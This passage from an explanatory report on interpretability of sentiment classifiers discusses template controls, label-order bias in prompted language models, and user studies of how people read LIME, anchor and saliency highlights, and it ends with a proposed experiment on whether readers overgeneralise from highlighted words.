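The order effect could also come from topic. The plot always comes last in this template, so a classifier that gives more weight to plots than to acting would produce the same pattern. Adding "The plot was X but the acting was Y" separates topic from position and raises the total to 1,600 sentences. Writers often use "but" to introduce the point they consider more important, so the order effect might shrink with "and" in its place, and this needs a separate control. The adjectives should be similarly common and sound natural with both nouns, and none should contain a negation, as "unconvincing" does.

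A prompted language model requires further controls. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses film reviews in five categories to illustrate one problem. If a model keeps answering "5" when the labels are listed in reverse, its judgement changes from "very positive" to "very negative". Two existing correction methods did not reduce this bias, so the order of the labels should vary. Neutral labels also help, such as the letters K and L that *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* used in one condition, with each letter standing for "positive" half of the time. Each sentence also needs several runs, because answers can differ between them.

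The 800 sentences reuse the same 40 adjectives, so they are not independent observations. If they were, the 70% would have a margin of error of about three points. At the other extreme, if the result depended only on which negative adjective a sentence contained, there would effectively be 20 observations and the margin would be about 20 points. Repeating the calculation with randomly resampled sets of adjectives would give a more realistic margin.

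### Templates and real reviews

The different checks support different conclusions:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Certain words fix the answer in altered copies of one text | Whether they do so in other real texts |
| Negation template | How often the classifier fails on one sentence pattern | How common that pattern is |
| Mixed-review test | Whether the chosen negative adjectives beat the chosen positive ones | Whether other words and longer reviews behave alike |
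| ExSum rule | How often the scores of one kind of word fall in a range across real reviews | What the classifier would answer if someone changed the words |

RoBERTa failed on 30.2% of the template sentences like the one about the pilot and Tuesday, yet it was right on 93.9% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contained negation. Few reviewers write like the template, so the failure rate on it is a poor guide to everyday accuracy. But the template exposes a weakness that can't be seen from the 93.9% and would matter if people began to use the classifier on more roundabout writing. Ribeiro and colleagues want such tests to complement benchmark datasets, because benchmark accuracy is not enough to judge a model. They also mention the known drawback that specially written test sets often don't resemble real text, and argue that invariance and directional tests reduce this problem because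 they can start from real messages.

The mixed-review test has the same drawback because all its sentences come from a template, which gives each adjective the same grammatical role and leaves out everything else a reviewer would mention. The test also puts praise first as often as criticism. Real reviewers may save their overall verdict for the end, so a classifier that learned to give the last clause more weight could be right to do so.

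One remedy is for a researcher to collect sentences from real reviews that praise one aspect of a film and criticise another, swap the two clauses where the result still reads naturally, and run both versions through the classifier. Replacing the adjectives with matched ones from the lists would test the word effect in sentences that people wrote. There would be fewer usable sentences, and someone would have to check each by hand. If the negative adjectives outweighed the positive ones in the template but not in these sentences, the template result would not support a general rule about reviews.

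## What people conclude from highlighted words

Zhou and colleagues argue that readers turn a few highlighted words into a general rule, but they didn't test this on readers. Other researchers have asked people to predict a classifier's answer on a new case, to edit a text until the answer changes, or to judge how much a highlighted word mattered. Only some of these studies concern sentiment. The classifiers they used are small by 2026 standards, though many of the findings are about the readers.

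### More confidence after one explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with anchors, which are sets of words or facts that determine a prediction, in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students worked with tabular data on income and rearrest and with a model that answered questions about two photographs, so none of the tasks involved sentiment.

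For the tabular data, the students first saw ten predictions without explanations and predicted what the model would do with ten new cases. They then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. For each photograph, they predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. They were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The figures in the last column of the table are approximate because they are products of the published averages.

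| Task | LIME explanations seen | Cases students felt able to predict | Correct, of those | Confident but wrong, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 15% |
| First photograph | One | 71.5% | 57.5% | 30% |
| Second photograph | None | 30.8% | 68.4% | 10% |
| Second photograph | One | 54.2% | 76.3% | 13% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 11% |
| Rearrest | One | 55.4% | 98.1% | 1% |
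| Rearrest | Two | 63.1% | 72.9% | 17% |
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 36% |
| Income | One | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28% |
| Income | Two | 78.5% | 89.9% | 8% |

On the first photograph, a single LIME explanation made students much more willing to predict but no more accurate, so their confident mistakes doubled. Correct answers rose from about 24% to 41% of all questions. Students had still learned something, since they got roughly half of the additional questions they attempted right when there were five possible answers. But that is a poor result for predictions they were supposed to make only when very confident. Students who saw an anchor instead attempted 31.9% of the questions and got 93.0% of those right.

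This pattern doesn't hold on the other tasks. On the rearrest data, one LIME explanation made students slightly more cautious and almost perfectly accurate, but a second lowered their accuracy below what it was with no explanation. On the income data, the second explanation helped a great deal. Only about 13 students saw LIME explanations for each task, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Many students commented that combining the weights from several LIME explanations was harder than applying anchors. The study is good evidence that a local explanation can make people overconfident, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

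Seeing more examples may help in general. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, people predicted a model's decisions more accurately after studying more explained cases and more varied ones.

### Predicting a film-review classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on the sentiment of film reviews, as well as on income data. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests in total. One version of the test had four stages:

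1. The students studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the classifier's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's answers for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers for the same new cases again.

In the other version, students saw the classifier's answer for one case, with or without an explanation, and predicted its answer for an altered copy.

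Hase and Bansal balanced the cases that the classifier got right and wrong. Otherwise a student could have done well by judging the review's sentiment themselves, because an accurate classifier's label usually matches a sensible reader's. Students also had to answer every question, so they couldn't raise their accuracy by skipping hard cases, as participants could in the anchors study.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the film-review classifier correctly 62.7% of the time, averaged over both versions. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8.6 to +10.6. The changes from four other methods, including anchors, ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, and none was statistically significant. On the income data, where students started at 70.7%, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, which was statistically significant.

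The difference may arise because the income data lists the same few attributes for every person, such as age and marital status, so what a student learns from one case applies to the next. Film reviews share far fewer words, and 16 reviews would contain only a handful of strongly positive words.

Someone who drew a badly wrong rule from the highlights should have predicted worse afterwards, and there is no clear sign of that either. The interval is wide enough to include moderate harm or moderate benefit. Averages could also hide a mixture of the two, for example if a student learned the right lesson about "dull" and the wrong one about "not".

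The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them with altered copies. So if readers feel that they understand the classifier after seeing a highlighted review, that is weak evidence that they do.

### Guessing an answer and changing it

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people a much more active task. They had 173 crowdworkers study classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right only about 60% of the time, while the BERT classifier was right 89.8% of the time. The researchers chose the task partly because people have few preconceptions about which words mark a fake, whereas they have many about which words mark sentiment.

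Each participant worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each one, they guessed the classifier's answer, then had three minutes to edit the review to change that answer without changing the experience the review described. They could turn "My husband and I" into "We", for example, but couldn't invent rude staff. The classifier's answer and confidence updated as they typed. Highlights appeared only during practice, after the guess, and also updated with each edit.

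Some participants saw highlights based on a student model, a simple classifier trained to imitate BERT. Its predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of additional hotel reviews. One of these groups also saw a list of the student model's 40 strongest words, 20 for each category.

| Shown during practice | Correct guesses | Answers changed in the test | 95% interval for answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
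| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 7.6% to 18.1% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 4.4% to 11.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 8.2% to 19.3% |
| Student model's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 15.7% to 27.4% |
| Student model's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.2% to 40.8% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. When people tried to change the answer, only the group with the word list clearly outperformed the group without explanations, by an estimated 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). Showing the student's weights alone gave an estimated gain of 7.3 points, which could be due to chance.

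A person can know something true about a classifier and still be unable to guess its answers. Suppose "Chicago" counts towards "fake" and "bathroom" towards "genuine". Someone who knows only about "Chicago" can delete it and probably move the answer towards "genuine". But to guess the answer, they would have to weigh "Chicago" against "bathroom" and every other word in the review. Participants could also watch the confidence change as they edited and keep the edits that worked.

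Results for a second classifier, a logistic regression, support this explanation. This model gives each word one fixed weight, so what people learn about a word in one review applies to others. Yet people who saw the weights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for those who saw nothing. Poor guesses therefore don't prove that people generalised wrongly, since they may have been unable to remember and add up dozens of small effects. The figures also combine practice and test reviews, including guesses made before people had seen many explanations, so they could understate what people had learned by the end.

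Of the two local explanations, only integrated gradients helped with the review on the screen. While those highlights were visible, participants changed 23.6% of answers, compared with 15.0% in the group without explanations. This advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed. LIME made no difference even during practice (14.4%), although participants followed its highlights closely. Of their first word substitutions, 67.2% were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of words. Edits to those words lowered the classifier's confidence less than edits guided by integrated gradients or the student model.

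The student's highlights and word list probably helped in two ways. The highlights gave a word the same weight in every review, so people saw the same weights repeatedly during practice, whereas a word's LIME score can change from one review to the next. The list also gave people words to insert that weren't in the current review. In the test, when the list was no longer shown, 18.2% of insertions still contained a listed word. Arora and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a simplified global description can be more useful than an explanation of one prediction, at least for changing the classifier's answers. Because the most successful group had both highlights and a list, we can't tell from the experiment how well a list would work alone.

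*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) also found that participants did much better with explanations of how the whole system worked than with explanations of individual decisions, which the paper calls "too local". People who saw Shapley scores wrongly believed that they knew how to change a feature to get a different outcome. The scores showed which features mattered, but not what would happen if their values changed. A reader makes the same mistake by assuming that a review would be classified as negative without the word "memorable".

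### Reading more into a highlight than its colour shows

Readers can also misjudge a single explanation before they generalise from it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with shaded words. They presented the shading as the output of a sentiment classifier and asked the crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

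The shading was random, so any connection between a word's meaning and its rating had to come from the readers. The strength of the colour influenced ratings by far the most, so people largely read the highlights as intended. But for the same shade, they rated strongly positive and strongly negative words as more important than nearly neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

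Longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight characters, probably because the coloured patch is larger. Based on these results, "memorable", with nine letters and a strongly positive meaning, would probably look more important than "for" highlighted just as darkly.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the test in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking system, and then in English with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores from a film-review classifier. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. A word's sentiment had no significant effect with the real scores, which weakens the case that readers exaggerate sentiment words in practice. But that study was less able to detect such an effect, because only about 3,000 of its 9,000 ratings used ordinary highlights, compared with more than 7,400 in the first study. Real scores may also give sentiment words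 darker shades, which would make the effect of colour hard to separate from the effect of meaning. The other ratings tested alternative displays, and bar charts removed the effect of word length.

The shading of nearby words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar test with 100 people, Wikipedia sentences and a fact-checking task. With random shading, a dark "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, while a dark neighbour from outside the phrase could make a word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, neighbours also affected the ratings, but in a different pattern. Readers might likewise blend the scores for "not" and "bad" in "not bad" into one impression, but the study didn't test negation.

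### Words that count in an unexpected direction

In Amazon product reviews, the negative-sounding word "problems" can indicate praise, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" can indicate a complaint, although it sounds positive, since people tend to mention it when a product doesn't fit. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found such words in logistic regression classifiers for five product categories. They asked 300 crowdworkers to judge whether words like these counted towards positive or negative sentiment.

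The 50 people who saw only the words were right half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers chose words whose effects seemed surprising or unclear, so this result doesn't mean that people misjudge half of all sentiment words. For ordinary words such as "great" and "terrible", intuition works well.

The other 250 people had different kinds of help. Some saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. This made their judgements more accurate, but they rated the chart no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no help. Combining the chart with typical phrases or example reviews improved both accuracy and these ratings. People could then see that the classifier's general rule about "problems" came from phrases like "no more problems".

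A general rule about a word also has to specify which collection of reviews it applies to. "Minutes" counted as positive in the classifier for car products, where customers praised quick installation, but as negative in the one for pet supplies, where products broke within minutes.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, observed how people react to unexplained highlights. Eight people read genuine and fake hotel reviews along with a classifier's answers and the words that had most influenced it. All eight reported confusion when they saw only the highlighted words. They tried to work out why words such as "Chicago" mattered, and when they couldn't, they either ignored the highlights or made up reasons with no basis in the classifier's behaviour. The paper doesn't report how many did each.

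When a short description accompanied each word, all eight began to reason about broader patterns. The description for "Chicago" was that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. Language models had proposed these descriptions, and the researchers checked that they helped those models detect fakes. The improvement was modest, with Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rising from 66.9% to 69.6%. This check shows that the descriptions reflect real patterns in the reviews, but the classifier may still use "Chicago" for a different reason. A convincing description could therefore lead a reader to replace their own invented rule with a language model's rule that is also wrong about the classifier.

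Readers have a reason to investigate a highlighted word that confuses them, such as "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. But "memorable" looks sensible in a positive film review, so they have little reason to ask where the classifier would give it less weight. The lab study included no sentiment task, so it can't show whether familiar sentiment words lead readers to infer more false rules for this reason.

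### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measured the general rule that people infer from highlighted sentiment words. Hase and Bansal recorded predictions for whole reviews, Schuff and colleagues asked about one word in one sentence, and participants in the Amazon study saw words but no highlighted reviews. A wrong answer in any of them could have causes other than overgeneralising.

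Researchers could test this directly by showing people several film reviews with explanations, then asking them about word scores in other reviews. They could compare the answers with the ExSum figures for RoBERTa, where about 90% of words more positive than "memorable" score above −0.01, but only about 3% score as high as "memorable" did. Someone who guessed 90% for both figures would be roughly right about the direction of the scores but would greatly overestimate their strength.

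The test would also need a group that sees the same reviews and predictions without highlights. Before they see any explanation, people may expect positive words to count heavily, so only the difference between the groups would be due to the highlights. A third group could see a chart of word scores from many reviews. If its estimates were closer to the true figures than those of people who saw only a few explained reviews, global information would have corrected the mistaken rule itself.
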